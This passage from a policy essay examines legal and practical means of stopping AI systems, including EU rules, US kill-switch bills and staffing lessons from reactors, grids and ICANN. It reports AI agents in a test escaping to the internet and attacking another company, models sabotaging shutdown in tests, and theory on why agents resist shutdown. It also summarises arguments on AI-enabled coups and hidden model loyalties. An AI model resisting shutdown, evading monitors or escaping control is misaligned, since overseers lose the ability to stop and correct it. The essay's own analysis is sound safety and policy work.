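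None of this expressly requires a qualified person to be available at all times. Article 14 is a rule about design, and a system designed for easy oversight can still run with nobody overseeing it. The best argument for a duty of constant availability combines the phrase about the period of use with the requirement that oversight match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could argue that software which ranks patients at 3 a.m. needs someone on duty then who can stop it. The hospital could reply that it has assigned two trained doctors, that both work day shifts, and that the Act sets no hours. The regulator's reading seems better for a system that can cause deaths overnight, but the Act sets no minimum number of overseers or response time, and it does not require hospitals to name a deputy. If both doctors resigned, the hospital would have to replace them, but neither article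 expressly requires it to switch the software off in the meantime.

The two-person rule comes closest to protecting continuity, because the deployer must stop acting on matches as soon as only one qualified person is on duty. By contrast, a system with a stop button keeps running if nobody is there to press it.

Companies and hospitals have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other European safety laws regulate.

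### Who could order a stop in the United States

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the most detailed American proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, on 23 July 2026. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company would be covered if it offered such a system to others online and earned at least $500 million a year from it.

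These companies would have to remain able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that nobody intended, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

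An order would take effect through these steps:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred and orders a proportionate response.
2. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns affected users where practicable and confirms that it has complied.
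3. The department checks compliance, for instance by inspecting the site, and reports to Congress.
4. The company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force. If the department does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for a review.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, so the government could not shut a system down itself. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a system at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the system.

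Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would give the government less power. It would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. A House bill with the same name followed on 24 September.

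Kennedy's bill would help if a developer could not stop its model. OpenAI could have stopped its model on 27 June, but its on-call staff let the agents' test continue. The bill would have left that decision with the same staff.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a third proposal, the Frontier Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could apply before a model's release, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act mainly concerns models already in use. Quick action on any of these bills was unlikely because the House was due to be away from the end of the week of 14 September until the midterm elections. Perez found in early October that Congress had enacted no law for stopping AI systems, and that state laws required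 reporting, assessment or disclosure but gave nobody the power to halt a running system.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful AI models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He returned to the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order does not require any company to install a kill switch. It gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Newsom conceded that a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", as quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

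| Measure | Who must keep the ability to stop | Who may order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers build it into high-risk systems; deployers assign people to use it | The deployer, which must suspend use if it has reason to see a danger | Adopted; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a large hosted model | The company, or Homeland Security after a covered incident | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
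| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Companies selling advanced models in the United States | The company | Fast-track attempt failed on 16 September 2026 |
| California's executive order | Nobody yet | Not yet decided | Recommendations due by 16 November 2026 |

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face attack

The drafters of the AI Kill Switch Act cannot have had the attack on Hugging Face in mind, although news reports presented the bill as a response to it. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack, when OpenAI did not yet know about it. OpenAI disclosed the attack two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. It is doubtful whether the bill's text would cover such an attack.

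The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents left that environment when they reached the internet and broke into another company. But it would still have to explain why the run was not "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The main model was also an unreleased prototype, and the bill applies to companies that make the technology available to others.

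The reporting deadline would also have been too long to ensure that Homeland Security heard about the attack in time to order a stop. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the department. OpenAI's responders opened a security incident on 5 July, so a report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

California's officials are considering a remedy for part of this problem. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the state's review includes widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover losses of control like the Hugging Face attack. Congress could make a similar change by dropping the exclusion for tests whenever an agent affects a computer outside the company. Developers could still provoke dangerous behaviour in a sealed environment without having to report each success.

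The bill's requirement for a "technical capability" also doesn't cover the people who use it. A company could comply even if only one employee knew how to operate the switch. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it, so the switch could be broken for weeks without a fine, or longer if nobody tried it and noticed. California is considering a better rule, under which an independent organisation would keep verifying that the switch works. The verifier would learn most by arriving unannounced and asking whoever is on duty to stop the model.

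### What stopped the systems in 1,213 incidents

Requiring a switch is useful only if people fail to stop harmful systems because a switch is missing. Perez tested this with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. He fixed the coding rules in advance, and two language models from different laboratories independently applied them to about 1,400 incidents. The models recorded whether anything had stopped the system, who had done it and, if nothing had, whether anything could have. He analyzed 1,213 of the incidents.

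In about 970 of the cases, or roughly 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, Perez looked at which element was missing. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly legal or institutional authority. Somebody was able to intervene, but nobody had a clear right to do so. For example, a video platform can delete a faked speech within seconds, but the politician shown in it may have no power to make the platform act. For vehicles, robots and AI agents, the missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system.

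Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous. A driverless car that hits a wall attracts attention at once, whereas a biased credit score may harm people for years before anyone complains. Autonomous systems may therefore be stopped more often overall, even though many of the cases in which nobody stopped them happened because the technology to do so was missing.

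The 80 per cent figure is probably too high for AI failures as a whole. If an engineer stops a faulty system within a minute, usually no harm follows and no one reports it, so the database misses many successful stops. Reports also tend to describe the damage in more detail than the options people had, so a coder, human or machine, often has to guess whether a stop was possible. Using two models from rival laboratories makes the result less dependent on one model's quirks, but models trained on similar text can make the same wrong guess. The contrast between missing authority and missing technology is more persuasive than the exact share because it follows from how the systems work.

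Because of this contrast, legislation needs different remedies for different harms. A statute can give someone the authority to order a deletion, which may be most of what is needed for faked videos and biased scores. If a robot or an agent has no stop mechanism, engineers have to build one before anyone can be authorised to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide for both the authority and the mechanism, but only for the largest companies and for grave incidents. Perez finds that existing institutions are weakest at dealing with small harms that add up and with catastrophes that happen too fast for a court or an agency to gather evidence. The bill's emergency orders address the fast catastrophes but leave the small harms to other laws.

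A working stop button can go unused even when everyone is allowed to press it. Perez describes an accident at Davis station near Boston on 27 February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. American law requires escalators to have a marked stop button, and anyone may press it, but nobody had the job of doing so. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later. A rule that any employee of an AI company may halt a model could fail in the same way unless somebody on each shift is responsible for halting it.

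### Why the activity can continue after a halt

An escalator is simple to stop because it is in one place and standing still is usually safe. Perez contrasts it with systems that are harder to halt. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the equipment down in a set order. On a railway, halting one train affects the trains behind it. Control of an AI agent is divided among the developer, cloud companies, customers and the owners of other systems the agent uses, so a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere.

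In a hypothetical case, a furniture chain uses an agent to buy timber. The agent's model runs on the developer's computers, while its harness runs on the chain's cloud account. The agent has delegated price research to a second agent, which uses another developer's model. At noon the government orders the first developer to stop its model, and the developer does so within a minute. The buying agent can no longer decide anything, but a script it scheduled that morning still sends out a bid at one o'clock. The research agent keeps emailing suppliers because its model is still running. A sawmill also loads a lorry to fill an order it accepted at 11:55.

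The developer has obeyed completely, but someone at the furniture chain still has to find and delete the script, stop the second agent and telephone the sawmill. The chain is the only party in the example that can see all three problems, but the AI Kill Switch Act would place no duty on it, because the chain does not earn $500 million a year from selling access to the model.

A developer can stop every copy of a model on its own computers if it knows where they are, although OpenAI found one more saved version of its main model days after it thought it had shut the model family down. It cannot stop copies that others have downloaded. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI also runs on phones, laptops and private networks. "You'd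 have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she says. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security must consider how a developer releases its weights when it updates the Act's definitions, but no order to the original developer could recall a file from thousands of private computers.

Some stops are also inherently too slow. Perez notes that physics determines how long a train needs to brake, and no rule can shorten that time. A regulator can instead set a speed limit so that trains can stop in the distance available. The equivalent for the timber agent would be an hourly spending cap. If the staff need an hour to notice a problem and react, the cap limits what the agent can spend in that time.

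AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in controlled tests. Theoretical work helps explain why designers cannot easily prevent this. Suppose an agent collects points for completing tasks and loses 1,000 points if it disobeys a stop command. It will obey if finishing the task earns 500 points, but if finishing earns 1,500, it gains 500 by disobeying. A larger penalty only raises the reward at which the agent disobeys. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any task reward. The designer therefore has to rank obedience above every other goal, so that the agent never weighs it against points. Even this works only if the surrounding equipment can cope with the transition to a safe state.

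The philosopher Elliott Thornley has derived a related trade-off, which Perez also describes. Some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience in pursuing distant results, can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the shutdown button. These results concern idealised agents, and present-day language models may resemble them only loosely, but the results are still a good reason not to let a failsafe depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez would have the law rely more on barriers outside the agent, such as permissions it cannot grant itself.

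### The case for a mandatory switch

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that no law now guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes one as saying that Congress should act before a crisis forces it to. Another compares the bill to a braking system that lets American AI accelerate, because customers will trust agents with more important work if the agents can be stopped. Congress made a similar demand of interstate railways in 1893, when it required them to fit brakes that let the engine driver control the speed of the whole train.

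The leading developers have already shown that they can halt their models, so for them a legal duty would mainly keep them from losing that ability. A company under financial pressure might neglect its shutdown tools, as it might any other maintenance that brings in no money. The duty would also help employees, since an engineer who asks for two days to repair a broken stop mechanism is much more likely to get them if her manager knows the company could be fined.

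Customers seem to be less well prepared than developers. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79 per cent lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60 per cent. It sells data security products and so benefits from alarming results, but even 60 per cent would be a serious gap. The American bills would do little to close that gap, because they target the companies that build or sell the models.

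### Objections and replies

The most common objection is disruption. Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that if a model became unavailable, the work that depends on it could stop overnight. Small firms are particularly exposed because they often rely on a single model.

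Paul's criticism of an open-ended duty is fair, but it applies much less to the AI Kill Switch Act, whose thresholds would exclude almost every maker of medical software. The bill also requires officials to consider the danger to critical infrastructure, and slowing a model may often be enough. Barlet's point still holds for a doctor whose software uses a large developer's model, since she would lose access to the model along with everyone else. The bill suggests moving her to an earlier version, but this works only if her software has been tested with that version. Otherwise she needs a way to work without AI for a while.

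Opponents can also argue that a government could misuse a stop power against a company it dislikes, and that a company that has lost its main product may be ruined before it wins in court. When the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it cited a way of bypassing their safeguards but, as Perez notes, disclosed no specific national-security finding. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on that by requiring a stated type of incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. Its appeal process is weak, however, because the department that issues a stop order also decides whether to reconsider it, silence counts as refusal, and the court has no deadline. Requiring a judge to confirm the order within a few days would protect companies better without delaying the stop.

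An intruder who gained control of a developer's shutdown system could cut off hospitals, banks and power companies at once, and might find this easier than attacking each of them. The bill reduces this danger by leaving the controls with each company, so there is no central shutdown control to capture. But an impostor could still call a developer and claim to speak for Homeland Security. The company needs a way to verify orders, and it could require two people to approve a full shutdown while letting one person suspend a single account.

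Wilson's objection that no single plug exists is the hardest one to answer with a shutdown switch at the developer. Perez accepts it and proposes several stop points instead. Each organisation that can halt part of an agent's work would have to remain able to do so. Public authorities would have emergency power over infrastructure, including cloud computing, and an enforceable right to the evidence they need. Because any of these stops can fail, he would also require backup channels and measures to contain and repair the damage.

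In the timber example, this would oblige the furniture chain to keep a way to halt its own script and its second agent. The developer, the cloud company and the chain would also need people who could act on the same night. The current American bills would not ensure that. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for carrying out an order and counts fines by the day. If Congress required the largest companies to act within an hour, they would have to keep somebody on call with the passwords, authority and training to do so. A furniture chain could hardly afford that, so a spending cap and an automatic stop outside working hours would be more realistic for its agents.

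## Keeping enough qualified people available: reactors, power grids and the internet's root key

American law sets a minimum crew for every shift at a nuclear power plant, and a plant with one running reactor needs four licensed people on site. Anyone who works too few shifts must stop doing the job until she has practised again. In the spring of 2020, the operator of New York State's power grid housed control-room staff at their workplace to protect them from Covid-19. The secret key that protects the internet's domain name system works only with the credentials of at least three of seven designated people. The laws that require a stop button for AI set no minimum number of people, except for the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification.

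### A minimum crew for every shift

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and the people who run them. It once required only one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call, according to its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC published higher staffing minimums in 1983, and plants had to meet them from January 1984.

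Reactor operators work the controls under the direction of senior operators. The staffing table in the Code of Federal Regulations (*10 C.F.R. § 50.54 Conditions of licenses*) requires two of each for a single running reactor. Two running reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators. A lone reactor in cold shutdown or refuelling still needs one of each, because the fuel keeps producing heat and somebody has to keep it cool.

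NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses* requires a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is running, and another licensed person at the controls. The AI Act might allow a hospital's software to be staffed only during the day, but staffing a running reactor that way would break its licence. NRC reviewers also look for enough licensed staff to fill five shift rotations, which is 20 people for a single reactor. Four crews working 40 hours each would cover 160 of the 168 hours in a week, so the fifth crew covers the rest, along with holidays, illness and training.

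A full crew can still make the wrong decision. The licensed operators on duty at Three Mile Island misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. American rules therefore also require tests of what the crew can do.

### Keeping a licence in use

A reactor operator's licence lasts six years, covers one plant and expires when the holder leaves her job. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires her to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. If she falls short, she must complete 40 hours under supervision before she can work alone again. Those hours include a tour of the whole plant and the shift handover procedures.

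She also goes through back-to-back retraining programmes of up to 24 months each, with a written examination and a yearly operating test. Under the standard programme, operators practise some events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, including the failure of an automatic control system. They can rehearse accidents on a simulator that closely resembles their own control room. Anyone who performs badly goes into a faster retraining course.

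This directly answers Bainbridge's worry that people who mostly watch a machine lose the ability to take over from it. An AI developer could easily copy the quarterly minimum by having everyone on its on-call list halt a test job and restore an earlier version of a model once a quarter. Copying the licence would be harder. A reactor changes little from year to year, but AI developers replace their models within months, so a model would be replaced before anyone finished a two-year course on it. It would make more sense to qualify people on the tools for stopping and restricting models, since those tools change more slowly, and to keep specialists on each new model available.

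The NRC makes a similar division. New plants can apply under rules called Part 53, which require them to explain how the crew will get help from an engineer when neither procedures nor training cover a situation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the engineer must have a degree in engineering or physical science, or a professional engineer's licence. She doesn't have to be on site. The plan must state where she will be, how quickly she will respond, how the crew will contact her and how she will see the plant's condition.

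Part 53 also lets an applicant propose its own minimum crew. The NRC says the old table, written for large water-cooled reactors, could require too many or too few people at a plant of another design. If safety in an accident depends on human action, the applicant must support its numbers with studies of the tasks staff would have to perform. NRC staff had earlier let the reactor company NuScale operate without a separate engineering adviser on each shift. They based this on a staffing test in a control room, a design that needed fewer operator actions, and evidence that the crew would have ample time to call for help. Once the NRC approves a staffing plan under Part 53, the plant must maintain that staffing until it has permanently closed and removed its fuel.

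AI developers that want to replace on-call staff with automatic shutdowns could face the same burden of proof. OpenAI, for example, might have to show in a test that two people can handle every alert its automatic tools leave to them.

Strict licensing protects the quality of reactor operators, but it also makes them harder to replace. Each licence covers a single plant, so a reactor that loses half its operators cannot borrow licensed replacements from another.

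### Living at the control centre

Power grids also need specialist staff around the clock. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues explain in *Developing back-up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics* that control-room operators work close together, so one infection can send a whole shift into quarantine. Without planning, an energy company could run out of operators within a few weeks.

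The New York Independent System Operator balances supply and demand on the state's high-voltage grid. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread through New York, about three dozen operators and support workers volunteered to live at its two control centres near Albany. They slept in trailers on the grounds and stayed away from their families and from colleagues outside. Their isolation made the virus less likely to enter the centres, and having two centres meant that an outbreak at one would not have disabled both.

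When staff are housed together, an infection that gets in may spread to the entire team. Mulhall and colleagues advise planners to weigh this risk against that of letting staff go home. They also recommend keeping crews from ever meeting and training people in one another's critical tasks. Water companies in the United States lend staff to one another through established networks. Reactor operators could not be lent this way because of their licences, and an AI developer would hesitate to give a competitor's engineers access to its weights.

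New York's arrangement resembles the bunker that Ilya Sutskever proposed for OpenAI's scientists, but it used two sites and kept the operators under the same regulators. It also depended on volunteers. A company can ask its staff to sleep in trailers for some weeks, but it could hardly ask them to do so for years. The trailers also would not have helped in a strike.

AI developers depend on people outside their offices too. Mulhall and colleagues cite a survey in which most data centres had trouble keeping enough operators and technicians before and during the pandemic. If a developer's remote controls fail, a data-centre technician may have to disconnect the machines by hand.

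### The root key and its seven card holders

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that an answer is genuine, which helps prevent it from being redirected to a false site. Each level authenticates the level below, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root key. Anyone who stole this key could forge answers for any name. If nobody could use it, the existing signatures would eventually expire, and computers that check them would start rejecting genuine answers.

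ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the internet's root key inside tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Either site can do the work if the other is lost. About four times a year, people meet at one of the sites for a ceremony to sign the working keys for the coming months with the root key. Each site has its own seven volunteers from the internet community in different countries. Each volunteer holds the key to an on-site deposit box containing a smart card. The device responds only when at least three of the seven cards are present.

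Another seven people hold parts of a code that would unlock the encrypted backups, and five of those people are needed for recovery. Nobody in either group ever sees the root key. The participants follow a published script, and ICANN broadcasts the ceremony online, so outsiders can check each step.

In February 2020 a safe would not open. The participants were present and had the right authority, but they could not reach the equipment for several days while a locksmith drilled into the safe. In April the pandemic kept most of the volunteers from travelling, so ICANN moved the ceremony from Virginia to California, where its own staff could attend. Volunteers sent their box keys ahead and watched over the internet while the staff took out the cards for them. The staff also signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three, in case the next meetings were impossible.

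The change kept the system running, but it weakened the quorum. The rule that three people must take part is meant to prevent any one organisation from acting alone, but that day ICANN's employees held enough cards to meet the requirement by themselves. The cameras and remote witnesses made misuse easy to detect, but they could not have physically prevented it. An organisation that expects emergencies would do better to decide beforehand who may act for an absent member, and to choose people it does not employ.

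ICANN could make these changes because it had weeks to prepare, whereas people who have to halt an AI agent may have only minutes. A late ceremony also did no immediate harm, because the old signatures were still valid.

### How likely a quorum is to work

The arithmetic of a quorum shows what an organisation gains and loses by requiring more people. Suppose that n people can act, that at least k of them must do so together, and that each is reachable with probability p, whatever happens to the others. The chance that enough of them are reachable is

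P(at least k of n) = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n,i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. For example, there are 35 ways to choose three people out of seven. The rest of each term is the probability that those i people are reachable and the others are not.

A quorum of three out of seven people fails when fewer than three are reachable. With p = 0.9, the chance that nobody is reachable is 0.00001 per cent, the chance of exactly one is 0.0006 per cent and the chance of exactly two is 0.017 per cent. These add up to about 0.02 per cent, so the quorum works 99.98 per cent of the time. If p falls to 0.5, it works only 77 per cent of the time.

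The same formula gives the risk of abuse. Suppose that each of the seven has an independent 2 per cent chance of being willing to misuse the power. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.98^7, or about 13 per cent. If three must act together, the chance that at least three are willing is about 0.03 per cent.

| People required, out of seven | Enough reachable if p = 0.9 | Enough reachable if p = 0.5 | Enough willing to misuse the power |
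|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99999% | 99.2% | 13% |
| 2 | 99.999% | 94% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 77% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 50% | 0.0005% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | Less than 0.0001% |

All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often the people in charge of an AI system are reachable or how many would abuse their position. With these inputs, requiring three people instead of one makes misuse about 500 times less likely and barely reduces availability if people are usually reachable. If they are reachable only half the time, requiring three makes the quorum fail almost one time in four.

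A person who answers the telephone should also count as reachable only if she has the access, authority, knowledge and time to act. If she has a 97 per cent chance of meeting each of these four conditions, and they are independent, she has only an 89 per cent chance of meeting them all.

### When one event removes many people

The formula assumes that absences are independent. A pandemic, a walkout or an order excluding people by nationality can keep many people away at once, and the figure of 99.98 per cent is then far too high.

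Suppose that p is 0.9 in normal conditions, which hold 95 per cent of the time, and that a pandemic or similar event lowers it to 0.5 for the remaining 5 per cent. The average is 0.88, for which the formula gives a failure rate of about 0.04 per cent. The true rate is about 1.15 per cent, some 27 times as high, because nearly all the failures happen during the bad 5 per cent. A manager who looked only at average attendance would therefore underestimate the risk.

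Some events leave too few people for a quorum. If five of seven engineers were foreign nationals without green cards, an order like the one that barred Anthropic's foreign staff from its newest models would leave only two. Replacing those two engineers' old telephones would not restore the quorum. If all seven worked for the same company and joined a threat to resign like the one at OpenAI in 2023, fewer than two might remain. Increasing the group from seven to twenty would not make it less exposed to an export order if all twenty had the same type of visa.

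It helps to choose people who differ in things such as employer, citizenship, home city and the network they use to log in. But protecting against one event can create exposure to another. ICANN's volunteers live in different countries, so a disaster in one place would spare most of them, though border closures in April 2020 affected nearly all of them. New York's grid operators were safe from border closures because they lived on site, where a single fire or infection could have reached many of them. A careful organisation would count how many of its people would still be available in each kind of event.

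Misuse can also have a common cause. Three people who would never act badly on their own may do so because their employer orders it, they share a political aim or one of them persuades the others. If a chief executive appoints all seven and can dismiss any who object, the 0.03 per cent in the table is a poor estimate of the risk.

### One person to stop, several to restart

Different actions can require different quorums. Automatic systems shut a reactor down when a measurement passes a safety limit, without anyone's agreement, but restarting it requires qualified staff. Under the NRC rule, a senior operator may in some circumstances be on call during normal running but must be at the plant during recovery from an unplanned shutdown. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests a similar difference for electricity supplies in case an AI system escapes control.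 People could shut down large power systems physically, by a route that no cyberattack could block, but two people would have to authenticate themselves in person before a restart.

A mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. An engineer who halts a test for no good reason loses the company some hours of work, but restarting it while the fault is still there lets the damage resume. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day after tests resumed on 7 July 2026. Gruetzemacher notes that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger. He would restart systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have verified that the danger is gone. Several people with different knowledge are more likely to notice if it is still there.

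When any one of seven people can order a stop, someone is almost always available, even if each is reachable only half the time. There is a 13 per cent risk that at least one of them would misuse the power, which is acceptable if the worst result is an afternoon's lost work.

Letting one person stop a system alone is not acceptable if stopping is itself dangerous. Suppose that one alarm in ten is genuine, that gathering two more people takes an hour, and that an hour of delay during a genuine attack causes $5 million of damage. Waiting then costs $500,000 on average. If halting a training run on a false alarm costs $50,000, stopping at once costs only $45,000 on average, because nine alarms in ten are false. But if the system dispatches ambulances, and halting it on a false alarm does harm equivalent to $10 million, stopping at once costs $9 million on average. It is then better to wait for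 the other two people, or to let one person take a milder step, such as returning the dispatchers to a manual list.

Gruetzemacher recognises this limit for the most drastic measures. A false alarm that shut down a country's power could cut off medical care, food and water, so he generally considers automatic triggers unsuitable for this measure. He leaves the decision to the highest political level and asks for very strong evidence first.

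Letting one person stop a system alone can also give that person control over whether the company operates at all. Suppose an engineer halts a model on Monday, a quorum investigates and restarts it on Tuesday, and she halts it again on Wednesday for the same reason. The rules could let her act alone once but require a second person if she wants to stop the system again without new evidence. She could still respond alone to a new danger.

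### Control of AI by a small group

People who can redirect a powerful AI system can use it for their own purposes as well as block its actions. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country. Leaders who tried this in the past needed soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom could refuse. If AI systems did that work, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

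They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a company or government could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey him. Someone with access to training could build in a secret loyalty, so that a model appears to serve everyone but favours one person at critical moments. Or a few people could keep the strongest abilities in planning, weapons design or cyberattacks for themselves, leaving everyone else with weaker systems. Their remedies include fixed rules about what AI systems may do for anyone, inspections for hidden loyalties and access for several independent parties.

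The argument depends on AI becoming able to replace most of the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, which it cannot yet do. It also assumes that other institutions with advanced AI would be too slow or too weak to resist. Still, the concern is relevant to any plan for continuity. A company worried about losing its experts might give a few trusted people the passwords to everything so that they can act in any emergency, which would keep the AI under human control but remove the checks on those people.

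Those who favor leaving control to a few people can reply that wider control is slower and makes secrets harder to keep. More people take longer to reach, and the table shows how quickly a large quorum fails when its members are hard to find. Each additional person with access to the weights is also another target for spies and blackmailers, which was the best argument for the American restrictions on Anthropic's staff. A developer that had to consult a dozen outsiders before repairing a dangerous fault might leave customers exposed for days.

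The objection about speed is stronger for stopping a system than for changing what it does. An emergency halt can stay with one person, but a decision to retrain a model, remove its safeguards or give it new powers can usually wait a day for more people to approve. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because people can approve a change without seeing what they protect, as ICANN's volunteers do without ever having seen the root key. An AI developer could similarly require the cards of three people with different employers before anyone changed a model's basic instructions, without giving any of them a copy of the weights.

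The three card holders would, however, need to understand what they were approving. A volunteer at a key ceremony can check each step against a script, but she could not use a script to find out whether new training data would give a model a hidden loyalty. Without independent advice, the card holders might approve whatever the engineers put in front of them, in which case the quorum would only cause delay.

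### Plans for an AI emergency

Researchers have begun to plan for an AI system escaping its operators' control, but their plans differ from reactor rules mainly in being less specific. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write down how staff should escalate a warning and hold regular exercises, and that governments consider compulsory reporting, set up channels for employees to disclose problems, and protect those who use them.

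Gruetzemacher proposes a more detailed response, which depends on the kind of incident. If AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, without any of them working against human control, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset. If a system is deliberately resisting control, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise stronger steps one at a time and keep each in place until they have checked that it worked. The measures fall into three classes:

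- Class 0 stays within a single facility, for instance isolating a system or putting limits on how fast it can act.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, such as a group of data centres or part of a network.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure on a large scale and accepts catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher suggests, as a rough threshold, using a class of measures only when the incident is doing about as much damage as the measures would. This helps officials think about the decision, but in the first hours nobody may know how much damage an incident is doing. His framework does not cover detection or verification, and he concedes that the borders between the classes are unclear. The framework would have been little help to the engineers on call at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, whose difficulty was recognising that anything was wrong.

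Reactor rules specify how many people with which licence must be in which room, whereas the plans for AI name organisations and levels of government. Gruetzemacher wants decisions on stronger measures to go to higher levels of authority, which makes abuse harder but adds people who may be asleep, travelling or out of office. He suggests that there may need to be a procedure for shutting down the infrastructure by default if nobody in charge of it can be reached. That is a sensible failsafe for a single data centre. For a power grid, a telephone outage could then cause a disastrous shutdown, so it would be safer to appoint deputies at each level, in different places, before relying on a default.

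Participants in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* asked for escalation thresholds agreed in advance and channels for governments to coordinate. Reporting laws provide some of these thresholds and channels. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare the reporting deadlines in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. China's guidelines for generative AI define four levels of severity and cover preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

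An official can learn from a report that something has happened, but she also needs to reach someone who can stop it. The attack on Hugging Face was over within three days, so a report filed on the last day New York allows could have come too late, even if the company had recognised the incident at once. Staffing plans for new reactors are a better model for a contact list, because they state where the expert will be, how fast she will answer and what she will be able to see. A similar list for an AI developer would also have to include the data-centre companies, and someone would have to ring the numbers now and then to check that they still work.

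Several exercises have rehearsed the decisions of senior officials. RAND's Day After AGI series simulates a meeting of the US National Security Council's most senior members during an AI crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants played American government departments and had to act on ambiguous information about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory. Such exercises can show which department thinks another is responsible, but they don't test practical details such as whether an engineer's password works.

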